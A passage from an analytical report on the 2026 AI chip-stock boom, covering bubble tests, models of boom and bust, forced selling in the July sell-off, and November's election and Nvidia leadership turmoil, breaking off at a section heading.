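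Some features help distinguish run-ups that crash from those that don't. In the US run-ups that crashed, 34% of companies had recently gone public or increased their share count by at least 5%, compared with 22% in the others. Volatility had also risen, young companies had outperformed older ones, and more of the gain had come in the second year. Chip shares looked vulnerable by the last measure in June 2026, because almost all of that year's gain came after March. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the US, so this evidence suggests that rapidly rising chip sales offer little protection. However, 40 run-ups is a small sample for testing so many features.

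### Why a likely crash has no date

If the risk is spread evenly over 24 months, a 53% chance of a crash within two years is about a 3% chance each month, and an 80% chance is about 6.5%. A crash is therefore unlikely to start in any given month, so a high two-year risk is not necessarily a reason to sell immediately.

Nine of the 21 crashes began within three months of the industry passing the threshold, but computer hardware kept rising for 17 months. On average, prices rose another 30% over six months before peaking. An investor who had bet against these industries might therefore have run out of money before the crash came.

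A crash does not even guarantee that prices end up below the level at which they first looked dangerous. If a price rises by a fraction u before its peak and then falls by a fraction d,

final price = starting price × (1 + u) × (1 − d)

After a 40% crash, the final price is still higher than the starting price if the rise before the crash, u, was more than 67%. Shares in precious metal companies passed the threshold in December 1979, rose another 108% in nine months and then fell 48%. This counts as a crash in the statistics, but two years after the threshold date the shares were still 9% above their price on that date, so an investor who had held them throughout made money.

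### Boom and bust without irrational investors

Prices can rise and collapse even if nobody makes a mistake. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a new technology starts in a few small companies because nobody knows how productive it will be. The risk is large for those companies but hardly affects anybody's total wealth. Investors can spread their money and almost ignore the risk, so they require only a low return and pay high prices.

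Good news about the technology raises expected profits, which pushes share prices up. It also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology, after which a disappointment would hurt everybody at once. Investors can't diversify that risk away, so they demand a higher return, which pushes share prices down.

The earlier Gordon example shows how this could work. The share costs $100, with a dividend of $4, a required return of 9% and expected growth of 5%. Good news raises expected growth to 5.5%, which lifts the price to $114. As adoption comes closer, investors raise their required return to 11%, and the price falls 36% to $73, although nobody has lowered their forecasts.

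Investors in the model never expect this fall. They don't know in advance whether the economy will adopt the technology, and on average they earn a fair return for their risk. The boom-and-bust pattern appears only afterwards, when historians pick out the technologies that succeeded. As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi show that the Nasdaq's sensitivity to the wider market doubled between 1997 and 2002. They find a similar increase for US railroad shares in the 1850s. But the Nasdaq's sensitivity would also have risen if technology companies had become a larger part of the market.

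The paper won a major finance prize, and Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) later applied its argument to AI. A few months after that, Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, argued that the mechanism is unlikely to produce a bubble. When they reran the model with its original code and settings, prices rose and fell only in a simplified version in which the economy could adopt the technology only on one preset date. When it could adopt at any time, prices rose steadily.

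This is because the share price always lies between two extremes, a high one if the economy never adopts the technology and a low one if it adopts immediately. When the decision date is fixed in advance, a little good news just before it can change the expectation from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the price drops toward the lower extreme. If the date isn't fixed, each piece of good news brings adoption forward only slightly, so the required return rises too gradually to outweigh the improvement in expected profits. Gutierrez and Ready got the same result with 16 other combinations of settings, though they could produce a bubble with extreme ones.

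They also looked for prices falling while profits were still improving, as the mechanism requires. In the dot-com bust, prices and profitability fell together, so weaker profits are the simpler explanation. In the AI boom, both were still rising when their data end in December 2025. The fall in chip shares since June 2026 would be a better test. If forecast profits kept rising as prices fell, that would fit Pástor and Veronesi's account, but also, equally well, forced selling or doubts about orders several years ahead.

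### How a test for explosive prices works

Another group of tests looks only at the path of the price, not its causes. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* explains the theory behind them. Suppose a price is the sum of F, the value of the expected cash flows, and B, an extra amount that buyers pay only because they expect to resell at a higher price. Buyers will pay B only if they expect it to grow at the return they require. If that return is 9% and buyers see a 20% chance each year that B will vanish, B has to grow by 36% in every year it survives (1.09/0.8 = 1.36). B soon makes up most of the price, so the price rises at an increasing rate.

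To detect this, the researcher regresses each day's price on the previous day's:

price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + u

Here μ is a constant, u is the day's shock, and the full version adds a few recent price changes. If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to some normal level. If δ equals 1, the price is a random walk, and past prices don't help predict the direction of the next move. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive. With δ = 1.001 and μ = 0, a share at $100 gains 10 cents on an average day, and at $200 it gains 20 cents.

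The researcher repeats the regression every day with all the data so far and calculates

test statistic = number of days × (estimated δ − 1)

A bubble starts when the statistic rises above a threshold and ends when it drops below one. The standard version of the test, which Phillips, Wu and Yu published in 2011, assumes that daily shocks keep the same typical size. Sarkar and Wells (2026) object in *Is There an AI Bubble?* that the shocks to AI shares vary considerably in size, and that the older test can mistake a turbulent period for an explosive one. They derived a version that allows for changing volatility, with separate thresholds for the start and end of a bubble. The statistic must stay above the first threshold for two months and below the second for one.

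### Twelve AI-exposed companies

Sarkar and Wells applied both tests to the six largest technology companies and the six largest semiconductor and AI-infrastructure companies.

| Period | Companies that the new test flags | Companies that the older test flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Tesla | All except Micron (Palantir had no listed shares to test) |
| 2022–2026 | Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Palantir, TSMC | All except Tesla |

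Three of the bubbles were still under way when the data ended in early 2026. TSMC's began in September 2025, and Alphabet's and Micron's began in October 2025. The new test found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, so the explosive growth it detected was confined to some companies.

The test flagged six of the twelve companies, more than chance would readily explain. The starting threshold is meant to give each company about a 10% risk of a false alarm, which implies one or two among the twelve. However, Sarkar and Wells chose the companies by their market value in March 2026, which favors companies whose shares had just soared. Their estimates for the whole period are also weaker evidence of bubbles than the dates suggest. Micron is the only company whose 95% confidence interval for δ lies entirely above 1. For Alphabet and TSMC, the data from 2022 to 2026 as a whole are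 compatible with a random walk.

Much of the disagreement between the two tests probably comes from their thresholds. These are the values for 1,000 trading days, or about four years.

| | Bubble starts above | Bubble ends below |
|---|---|---|
| Older test | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sarkar and Wells | 0.69 | 3.45 |

A share that rose smoothly by 10% a year, an ordinary return, would have a statistic of 0.38 after four years. The older threshold would classify that as a bubble, but the new one would not. A smooth rise of about 19% a year would pass the new threshold too. Noise in real prices tends to lower the estimate of δ, so an actual share would usually have to rise faster to pass.

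The threshold for ending a bubble is odder, because a statistic of 2 is high enough to start a bubble but also low enough to end one. Sarkar and Wells argue that the end needs its own threshold because the price has already been explosive by then, and they set the value by simulation. But their simulated values jump from −0.3 for 500 days to 4.6 for 900, while the formula they adopted gives 3.1 and 3.4. The end dates are therefore less reliable than the start dates.

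Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from January to August 2024 in their charts, but from November 2023 to September 2024 in their discussion of the results. The second set of dates fits their explanation that the bubble began with a surprisingly good earnings report in November 2023. They treat this match as support for their method, but it is weaker support when the start date differs by two months between the charts and the text.

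Nvidia's bubble also ended without much of a collapse. Its shares reached $147 in November 2024, and by March 2026 the company was worth $4.49 trillion, almost 30% more than just before the DeepSeek sell-off. The test can detect only one bubble per company, so it could not have detected a second one during that rise.

The method works better for the 1990s, but mostly in hindsight. It dates the Nasdaq's bubble from April 1995 to September 2000. The index peaked in March 2000 at about six times its April 1995 level. Even at its low in October 2002, it was about a third higher than when the bubble supposedly began. An investor who sold at the first signal and never bought back would have done worse than one who held through the entire crash.

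### When profits explode as well

The test uses only prices, so it can't distinguish a bubble from explosive growth in a company's profits. Micron's quarterly earnings rose thirteenfold in the year to May 2026, so its share price would probably have looked explosive even if investors had valued the company perfectly. The test put the start of a bubble in October 2025, before Micron's shares roughly quadrupled between New Year and late June 2026.

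Sarkar and Wells published their paper in May 2026, so their data don't include the chip index's record quarter, when it gained 88%. That gain might well have pushed the index over the threshold, but crossing it would only have confirmed the undisputed fact that prices were rising unusually fast.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* recommends combining price tests with other evidence, including the part of the price that remains after allowing for fundamentals:

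unexplained part = log(price) − log(estimated value of future cash flows)

A growing gap is stronger evidence of a bubble when it coincides with explosive prices, extreme optimism and weak AI revenue, though it isn't proof. Any estimate of the gap is also subject to the joint hypothesis problem. In the first half of 2026, profit forecasts for chip makers rose about as fast as their share prices. A test on prices could then indicate a bubble while a test on the ratio of price to forecast profit indicated none, and which was right would depend on whether the companies earned the forecast profits.

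## The July 2026 fall in chip shares: news or forced selling

The chip index fell 21% in July 2026, its worst month since October 2008. 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026) put the loss in market value at $2.2 trillion. The index closed up or down at least 4% on almost half of the 22 trading days. Micron lost 29% and Intel 35%, but Nvidia and Broadcom ended the month higher. On July 29 the index was about 29% below its June record, but it rose 8.3% over the last two trading days and ended the month 23% below the record.

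Investors may have sold because they learned something that made AI spending look less profitable. Or lenders, fund rules and risk limits may have forced them to sell, in which case the fall is poor evidence about the AI buildout.

### Bad days and good results

| Date | Share prices | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1–2 | Micron down over 10%, then SK hynix −14.6% and Samsung −9.1% in Seoul | Fear of a glut; oil near its prewar price |
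| July 16 | US chip shares −4.3% | TSMC's profit up 77%; US and Iranian air strikes; Kimi K3's release |
| July 17 | Chip index −1.6%, and −18.2% for the month so far | TSMC's higher spending plan; fear of a rate rise |
| July 28 | Micron −8.9%, South Korea's Kospi index −10.8% | Chinese progress in chip equipment; oil and bond yields down |
| July 30–31 | Chip index +8.3% | Microsoft's strong results; a hedge fund's sale of its shares |

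Fear of a glut was one of the first explanations for the fall. ABC News' *Wall Street quietly mixed as chip companies continue to lose ground* (2026) mentioned concern that Big Tech's heavy investment would create too much supply. Memory makers were also planning to expand. Vontobel's *Reality check for artificial intelligence* (2026) put SK hynix's long-term plans at more than $750 billion and Samsung's at more than $1.7 trillion, though much of that spending would come after 2030. Vontobel, an asset manager that saw the fall as a chance to buy, found no signs of oversupply in August.

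A glut does not easily explain why makers of chip equipment fell as much as Micron. By July 17, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials had each lost between 26% and 30% for the month (van Doorn, 2026, *How your winning stock-index fund can turn on a dime*). These companies get more orders when chip makers build factories, at least for some years. Progress by Chinese equipment makers would hurt them more directly. A Morningstar analyst quoted in *Wall Street's flip from AI to less-loved stocks accelerates* (2026) blamed such progress for the sell-off of July 28, but most of the month's losses came earlier.

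The war between the United States and Iran may explain the fall in chip shares better on some days than on others. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026) reported that the two countries were exchanging air strikes on July 16. But when memory shares collapsed in Seoul on July 2, oil cost about what it had before the war. On July 28, chip shares dropped even though oil fell 4.4%, the yield on ten-year US government bonds slipped from 4.65% to 4.60%, and traders thought a rate rise less likely. The S&P 500 gained 0.2% that day.

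Doubts about AI spending are harder to rule out. Analysts in ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) named them alongside profit-taking and interest rates. Yet in the last week of July, Amazon and Microsoft confirmed plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and in the autumn the hyperscalers largely kept to their spending plans. TSMC raised its forecasts for revenue and for its own capital spending, but its shares still lost 15% in July. If investors had changed their minds about anything, it was probably orders in 2028 and later, about which a quarterly report contains little information.

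### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose a hedge fund has $10 billion of its own money, borrows another $10 billion and holds $20 billion of chip shares. If the shares fall 20%, the holding is worth $16 billion and the fund's own money shrinks to $6 billion. It now holds about $2.70 of shares for each dollar of its own. If its lenders allow only $2, they make a margin call, a demand that the fund add cash or reduce its debt. Without new cash, the fund has to sell $4 billion of shares to repay debt. The sale pushes the price down further and may trigger margin calls at other funds.

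Some funds face a similar limit without borrowing. A fund that aims for steady risk sets its position by a rule such as

position = assets × target volatility / measured volatility

If measured volatility rises from 40% to 60%, the fund sells a third of its shares, even if the volatility came partly from days when prices rose. In July, the chip index's volatility over the previous 60 days reached its highest level since the start of the pandemic, according to 金融界.

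Crowding makes these sales worse. Momentum funds buy shares that have recently risen, so they tend to own the same ones. When one has to sell, the others lose money and move closer to their own limits, while buyers can wait for a lower price.

Leveraged funds have to trade every day. These exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) promise a multiple of the daily return on an index or a single share. Let A be the fund's assets at the previous close, L the promised multiple and r the day's return. The fund starts the day with exposure to A × L of shares, directly or through derivatives, and price changes turn this into A × L × (1 + r) by the close. Its assets are then A × (1 + L × r), so for the next day it needs exposure of A × L × (1 + L × r). The difference is

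required trade at the close = A × L × (L − 1) × r

A fund with $10 billion of assets and a multiple of 3 starts with exposure of $30 billion. After a 5% fall, its exposure is $28.5 billion and its assets are $8.5 billion. Three times its assets is now only $25.5 billion, so it must sell $3 billion. After a 5% rise, it must buy $3 billion.

Funds that bet against a share also sell after it falls, which adds to this selling. For a fund that promises twice the opposite of the daily return, L is −2 and L × (L − 1) is 6. For a fund that promises twice the daily return, the result is 2, so the first fund sells three times as much as the second if they are the same size.

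The formula leaves out money that investors add or withdraw. A fund with a multiple of 3 buys $3 of exposure for each new dollar, and these purchases can exceed the sales that the formula implies.

### Leveraged funds in Seoul and New York

In May 2026, fund companies in South Korea introduced funds designed to deliver twice the daily return of Samsung or SK hynix shares. The funds' combined assets peaked at 17.6 trillion won (about $12 billion) and had fallen to 9.92 trillion won by late July, according to *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026). By the formula, a 10% fall in both shares when assets were at their peak would have required sales of about 3.5 trillion won ($2.5 billion). That is a lot to sell at the end of one trading day, since foreign investors' net sales over all of October 13 were $3.4 billion.

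The funds also traded heavily for their size. In early July, leveraged and inverse funds of all kinds held 7% of the assets in Korean exchange-traded funds but made up 31% of their trading by value (최, 2026, *미국도 있는데 왜 한국만 시끄럽나"...'삼전닉스' 쏠림에 K-레버리지 몸살*). Korean regulators blamed the single-share funds for part of the turmoil even before July. On June 22, the head of the Financial Supervisory Service said he regretted not having blocked them (科技新報, 2026, *個股型槓桿 ETF 引爆韓股海嘯，台灣人瘋「正二」該警惕什麼*). By then, the Korean market had halted trading twice that month.

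Over a longer period, however, these funds may have supported share prices. 김 (2026), in *반토막 난 '삼전닉스' 레버리지⋯한 달간 7兆 흡수*, reported that investors put a net 7.3 trillion won into them between June 16 and July 15. Nearly all of it went into four funds that bet on rising prices, and those funds would have had to buy about 14 trillion won of exposure with the money. Samsung and SK hynix fell by 24% and 19% over roughly the same period. If the funds' assets averaged 14 trillion won, the formula implies net sales of only about 6 trillion won. So the funds probably bought more than they sold that month. They could still have deepened the fall on days when little new money arrived.

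In New York, the best-known fund of this kind is SOXL, which promises three times the chip index's daily return. Korean private investors bought it too (Lee, *Korean investors flock to leveraged US ETFs, take another hit*, 2026). On July 28, an unleveraged fund that tracks the chip index fell 4.8% (第一财经, *芯片股继续暴跌，连续第四个交易日下挫*, 2026). SOXL would have had to sell about $2.9 billion that afternoon for every $10 billion in its assets. Estimating total sales by SOXL and its competitors requires their daily assets and inflows. The inflows may again have been large, since investors put a record $12 billion into semiconductor funds in the last week of July, and a triple-leveraged fund was among the most popular.

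### The hedge fund that had to sell

The clearest case of forced selling was at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded in 2024. It owned shares in memory makers such as SK hynix, Sandisk and Micron, and in the AI cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave. It also bet against software companies such as Adobe, whose shares rose. On July 30, Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that the fund was trying to meet its lenders' margin requirements.

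Reports of the fund's size differ. Faber called it a $24 billion fund, while 财联社's *华尔街“AI股神”，据传卷入强平风暴* (2026) put its assets in early July at $45 billion. That day Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, bought the part of the fund's stock portfolio that was financed with borrowed money, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). The shares were worth about $16 billion, and Citadel paid over 10% less, according to *拯救AI交易？* (张, 2026). The fund probably would not have accepted a discount of about $1.6 billion or more if it could have waited to sell.

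But $16 billion is small next to the chip index's $2.2 trillion loss. Even if each dollar of sales lowered market value by five dollars, as Gabaix and Koijen estimated for the stock market as a whole, the total drop would be $80 billion, or less than 4% of the loss. Citadel also took the shares over privately, so they weren't sold on the open market.

The fund could have had a larger effect through other traders' expectations. Mike Zigmont, a trader at Visdom Investment Group, told 张 that some people learn early when a large borrower is in trouble and sell before it does. The fund's lenders had been offering its holdings to possible buyers, so word could have spread. Such early selling would help explain the last days of the fall better than the first weeks. The index had already lost 18.2% by July 17, according to 鉅亨網's *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘* (2026), and those losses brought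 the fund down.

### What investors said and what they did

In Bank of America's July survey, most fund managers called chip shares the most crowded trade, but none reported betting against them. The two answers are compatible because the first is about what other investors own. A manager who thinks a trade is crowded may still expect it to make money, or may fear missing further gains. The managers could also have reduced their holdings without betting on a fall.

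Investors put around $12 billion into US semiconductor funds over two weeks in June, then withdrew around $11 billion in the week to June 24, the largest weekly outflow this century, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What’s next?* (2026). The record inflow came five weeks later, after prices had fallen by more than a quarter. Private investors probably made many of these trades, and a survey of professional managers does not cover private investors.

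Crowding can deepen a fall, but it doesn't determine when the fall starts. The index was already below its record by the time of the July survey. An investor who sold on July 13, with the index down 11%, would still have avoided a further loss of about 27% by the end of November, but that is a single case. To find out whether the survey predicts returns, a researcher would have to compare many months of answers with the returns that followed. The comparison should allow for earlier gains, since managers are likely to call a trade crowded once it has risen a lot. The survey's questions on overinvestment and an AI bubble need the same test, and a manager can answer yes to either and still own chip shares.

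### Judging July by its traces

Forced selling should not change profit forecasts, and in July forecasts moved much less than share prices. Van Doorn put Micron's forward price-earnings ratio at 5.7 on July 17, down from about 8 in late June. The ratio fell by 29% and the share price by about 26%, so analysts' profit forecasts stayed about the same or rose slightly. The chip index's ratio fell by 12%, from 26 to 22.8. The index itself fell by about 15% counting from June 29, or 18% counting from June 30, which implies that forecasts fell by between 3% and 7%. The ratios of 26 and 22.8 come from different data providers, so even that range is uncertain.

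The forecasts cover only the next twelve months, so they could have stayed fairly stable even if investors had become less confident about later years. In the earlier Gordon example, the share loses about 22% if investors lower their forecast of long-run growth from 5% to 3.9%, even though next year's dividend stays the same. Analysts' forecasts for 2028 and beyond would be a better test, but few analysts publish detailed ones, and those who do may be slow to change them.

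A second sign is that the losses were concentrated among the shares that had risen most in the first half of the year. Van Doorn lists 14 companies in the index that had fallen at least 20% by July 17, and 12 of them had more than doubled between New Year and the end of June. Nvidia, which had gained only about 8% in that period, was the only one of the index's 30 companies still up for the month. It should have fallen too if investors had simply been selling the most widely held chip shares. This pattern is what one would expect if momentum funds were cutting their positions.

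It also fits a change of opinion, since the shares that had risen most depended most on optimistic expectations. *The Great Semiconductor Valuation Reset*, an anonymous commentary (Street Alpha, 2026), argues that investors had become less willing to pay for distant profits, and that Nvidia held up because it was already earning them. But Micron was earning record profits too, and its shares fell 29%. The argument explains Micron's fall only if investors thought those profits would soon disappear.

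The rebound is better evidence of forced selling. After news of the sale to Citadel, Nebius rose more than 30% from its low the day before, and Bloom Energy as much as 40%. Bloom makes fuel cells and has no memory business, but Situational Awareness had owned about 2% of it. The chip index rose only 8.3% in two days. Shares that have fallen furthest often bounce most, and Microsoft's strong results, published the evening before, encouraged investors. But those results don't easily explain why the hedge fund's holdings rose so much more than other AI shares.

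Prices did not return to their old level, however. By mid-August the chip index was at 12,621, according to *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*. It had regained about half of its loss since June 22 but was still 14% below the record. The index lost more than 10% in each of October and November and ended November at 9,438.71, so it must have been above roughly 11,650 at the end of September. That is higher than at the end of July, but may have been as much as 20% below the record.

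By mid-August, the index had regained about half of its July loss. Forced selling probably caused less than half of the fall, because some of the recovery came from good results. The half that was not regained lasted too long for July's margin calls to be a likely cause, and lower expectations for chip makers' profits after 2027 explain it more easily. Investors may also have required a higher return, but bond yields rose too little that month for this to explain much. Daily records of hedge funds' holdings and borrowing would allow a more exact split, but only the funds and their lenders have them.

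## November 2026: an election and a change of chief executive at Nvidia

The chip index lost 15.4% in October 2026 and 11.7% in November. According to Ehsan, it had not fallen by more than 10% in two consecutive months since the autumn of 2008. The comparison makes the losses sound worse than they were, because in 2008 the index fell by more than 10% three months in a row and lost 44% in total, compared with 25% this time. If the index had closed 1.9% higher on November 30, November's loss would have been below 10% and the comparison would not have applied.

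Part of October's loss came on October 22, after Meta's results. The biggest news in November was less directly about AI spending. Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, and Nvidia's chief executive left and then returned.

| | Chip index at the close | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| October 30 | 10,688.80 | |
| November 12 | about 10,506 | −1.7% |
| November 20 | 8,408.59 | −20.0% |
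| November 23 | 9,588.05 | +14.0% |
| November 24 | 8,832.50 | −7.9% |
| November 30 | 9,438.71 | +6.9% |

The levels for November 20 to 24 follow from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (2026). The November 12 level follows from a price during the next morning's trading, given in a Chinese news report, 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌6%* (2026).

The index had its worst day of the year on November 5, when it fell 12.25%. But it ended the period before November 12 only 1.7% lower, so it must have gained about 12% over the other eight trading days of that period, perhaps partly before the election. Most of November's loss therefore came in the six trading days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned.

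### A known result that moved prices a day late

On Wednesday, November 4, when investors knew that Democrats had won both houses of Congress, the S&P 500 rose 1.6% and the Dow Jones index rose 3%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, mentions hopes that a divided government would mean steadier policy. Oil prices also fell more than 8% that day, which could have lifted shares regardless of who won.

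On Thursday the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the chip index had its steepest fall since March 2020. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) attributed the fall in chip shares to fears that the Democrats would restrict data center construction. In an event study of the election, the S&P 500's rise over a one-day window would suggest that investors welcomed the result, but its fall of about 2.8% over a two-day window would suggest the opposite.

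One possible reason for the delay is that investors first considered what the result meant for Congress and only later what it meant for data centers. Voters had also passed most of the 41 ballot measures about slowing data center construction, and several states had elected new Democratic governors who might pause projects. Some investors noticed at once. On Wednesday the power producer Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell 13%. As with DeepSeek's R1, specialists may have understood the news before everybody else.

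But there was other news on Thursday. Asian shares had dropped overnight, with South Korea's Kospi index down 5.3%. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm fell about 11% each after weak earnings in the technology sector, and oil prices rebounded. Any of these could have started the selling, and people could then have blamed the election afterwards.

The selling also spread during the day. Gioino reported on Thursday afternoon that four of the S&P 500's eleven sectors were still rising, with consumer staples up 1.5%. By the close, all eleven were down. A limit on data centers is no reason to sell shares in companies that make soap and breakfast cereal, so some investors were probably selling whatever they could. Jay Hatfield, chief executive of Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the selling "a true panic", although he thought it was entirely about chip shares and AI.

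### Limits on construction or weaker demand

Fear that governments will limit construction and doubt about whether people want AI both reduce expected chip sales, but they should affect the hyperscalers differently. If nobody can build new data centers, computing becomes scarcer and the owners of existing ones can charge more for it. Hyperscalers also lose the chance to invest, but that costs their shareholders little if each dollar of planned spending would have brought in only about a dollar. A chip maker, by contrast, loses its profit on every canceled order.

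| | If governments limit construction | If demand for AI weakens | November 4 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Fall | Fall | Nvidia −3% | Chip index −12.25% |
| Power and cooling suppliers | Fall | Fall | Vistra −14%, Vertiv −13% | Utilities and industrial companies fell |
| Hyperscalers | Hold up or rise | Fall | Some of the largest technology companies rose | The largest technology companies fell |

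Wednesday's moves fit fairly well with investors fearing limits on construction. Gioino adds that CoreWeave and other small AI cloud companies fell heavily because a slowdown in permits would hurt them before it hurt the hyperscalers they serve. The smaller companies have fewer finished data centers with which to profit from a shortage.

Weaker demand or a general retreat from technology shares would better explain Thursday's moves, and the differences between chip makers favor a general retreat. By Thursday afternoon AMD and Micron had each lost about 15%, while Nvidia had lost almost 9%. Nvidia gets 93% of its revenue from data centers, so its shares should have been among those that fell most if investors were worried mainly about data centers. Nvidia also held up better in July than chip makers whose shares had risen much more.

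The size of the fall is also hard to explain by construction limits alone. In the earlier Gordon example, where investors require 9%, the share loses about 12% of its value if every future dividend arrives a year and a half late. A pause in some states would delay only part of the industry's sales, since companies can build in other states or abroad. To explain the fall, investors would have had to expect nationwide limits or a very long pause, even though President Trump could veto any limits the new Congress passed.

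Twelve days later, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January, 12% more than the previous quarter. Customers had therefore not cut their orders in response to the election. The forecast is weaker evidence about limits on construction, because most chips delivered by January go into data centers that already have permits.

### Nvidia's chief executive resigns

Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since its founding in 1993, resigned on November 12 after reports of extramarital relationships, one of which had raised national security concerns. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

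Nvidia's shares fell 4.34% that day, while those of its competitors Broadcom and AMD rose more than 5%. Investors probably expected Nvidia to lose business to them, since doubts about demand for AI chips should have lowered all three stocks.

The next morning AMD was down 10%, Broadcom almost 7% and Nvidia 4%, according to 每日经济新闻. Within a day AMD and Broadcom had lost more than they had gained. Either investors had changed their minds about who would benefit, or other news was moving chip shares more than the resignation did.

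The 4.34% is also a poor measure of how much investors thought Huang was worth to Nvidia. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026), the board had already been preparing to remove him. If investors expect an event with probability p, the price already reflects part of it, and

reaction on the day = (1 − p) × full effect

If investors had already thought his departure two-thirds likely, a full effect of −13% would produce a fall of about 4.3% on the day. The rest of the fall would have come earlier, as the reports appeared, mixed with the reaction to the election and other events.

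### Strong results, falling shares

Nvidia published its results on November 17, five days after the resignation. They beat forecasts on most counts.

| | Result or company forecast | Analysts' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, August to October | $115.8bn | $109.1bn |
| Gross margin, August to October | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Revenue, November to January | $130bn, plus or minus 3% | $125.25bn |
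| Gross margin, November to January | 71–72% | 71.7% |

Nvidia reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. It also raised its forecast for the following year, according to Oreskovic's *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (2026). The shares rose nearly 4% in after-hours trading but soon lost that gain. They had closed at $156.14 before the results, according to The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Catch A Bid, As Earnings Beat-and-Raise Clears First Hurdle* (2026). By Thursday's close they had fallen 6.5% in two days, to about $146.

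One explanation is that the results surprised investors less than the table suggests. Nvidia had beaten revenue forecasts for 17 quarters in a row, so many investors must have expected it to do so again. The lower margin forecast also means gross profit will grow by only about 7% while revenue grows by 12%, though analysts had expected that.

Investors also had concerns that strong sales did not resolve. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) reported that analysts now saw Nvidia's execution as a bigger risk than near-term demand for AI. Investors wanted to know who would run the company and whether the new chief executive would keep financing customers. The US government had tightened its licensing rules for chip shipments to Southeast Asia. On the day of the results, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange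 Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was investigating Nvidia.

Interest rates may also have played a part. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported that minutes published on Wednesday showed almost all Federal Reserve officials leaning toward a rate rise in December. But the Nasdaq Composite, which is full of technology shares, gained 0.4% that day, so higher rates alone do not explain why Nvidia's rally failed.

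### What drove the fall of November 20

On Friday, November 20, the chip index fell 10.73% and Nvidia fell 14.01%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) linked Nvidia's fall to reports that the SEC was examining the company's accounting. Reuters had reported the SEC's examination that day, and *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) repeats Reuters' caution that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

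Prices during the day suggest that Nvidia did not lead the fall. *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gives prices from about an hour after trading began, and *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (이, 2026) lists the closing losses.

| | About 10:30 a.m. | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Chip index | −6% | −10.73% |
| Nvidia | more than −5% | −14.01% |
| AMD | more than −7% | −13.25% |
| Broadcom | more than −7% | −12.19% |
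| SanDisk (memory) | more than −12% | −16.05% |

In the morning Nvidia fell slightly less than the index. It then lost about another 9% by the close, while the index lost 5%. The accounting news probably explains much of Nvidia's extra loss that afternoon, but not why investors sold memory shares so heavily from the start.

Even Nvidia's full loss directly accounts for little of the index's fall. If Nvidia had a weight of 12%, the most the index rules allow at a rebalancing, its loss took 1.7 percentage points off the index, so the other companies must have lost about 10% on average.

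Higher interest rates are an unlikely cause, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.05% to about 4.91% that day. Investors were moving into safer assets. Consumer staples rose, unlike on November 5, while CoreWeave lost 12% and bitcoin 5%. One cited reason is growing caution about the profitability and financing of AI infrastructure. No single announcement that Friday explains such a broad loss. The simplest explanation is that a week-old sell-off continued and the accounting report made it worse.

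Nvidia closed at $125.53 a share, about 48% below its October 6 peak. It had just earned $2.70 a share in one quarter, so investors were paying 11.6 times a year's earnings at that rate. That is close to the earlier figure of 11.1 for a company whose profit never changes, even though Nvidia had forecast higher sales three days before. Investors probably either expected its profit to rise for a while and then drop, as with Micron in June, or demanded a much higher return because of the investigations.

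### The reinstatement

On Monday, November 23, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*, recalls that the board's chairman had ruled this out the Wednesday before. Investors therefore can't have thought it likely, so by the formula above, the share price should have moved by nearly the full effect of his return.

Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% during trading. *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (Hilotin, 2026) put the gain in market value at nearly $1 trillion. That is a large gain for a change of chief executive, equal to more than three and a half years of Nvidia's profit at the latest quarter's rate.

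The announcement contained other good news, however. The board said senior US officials had given it confidence that Huang posed no national security risk. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that President Trump had called for the reinstatement and took credit for it. Investors could conclude that the administration would protect Nvidia, which matters for export licenses and perhaps for the SEC's investigation, though Congress was still investigating. The shares had also fallen 14% the trading day before, so part of the gain may have reversed an excessive fall.

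### How much one company can move an index

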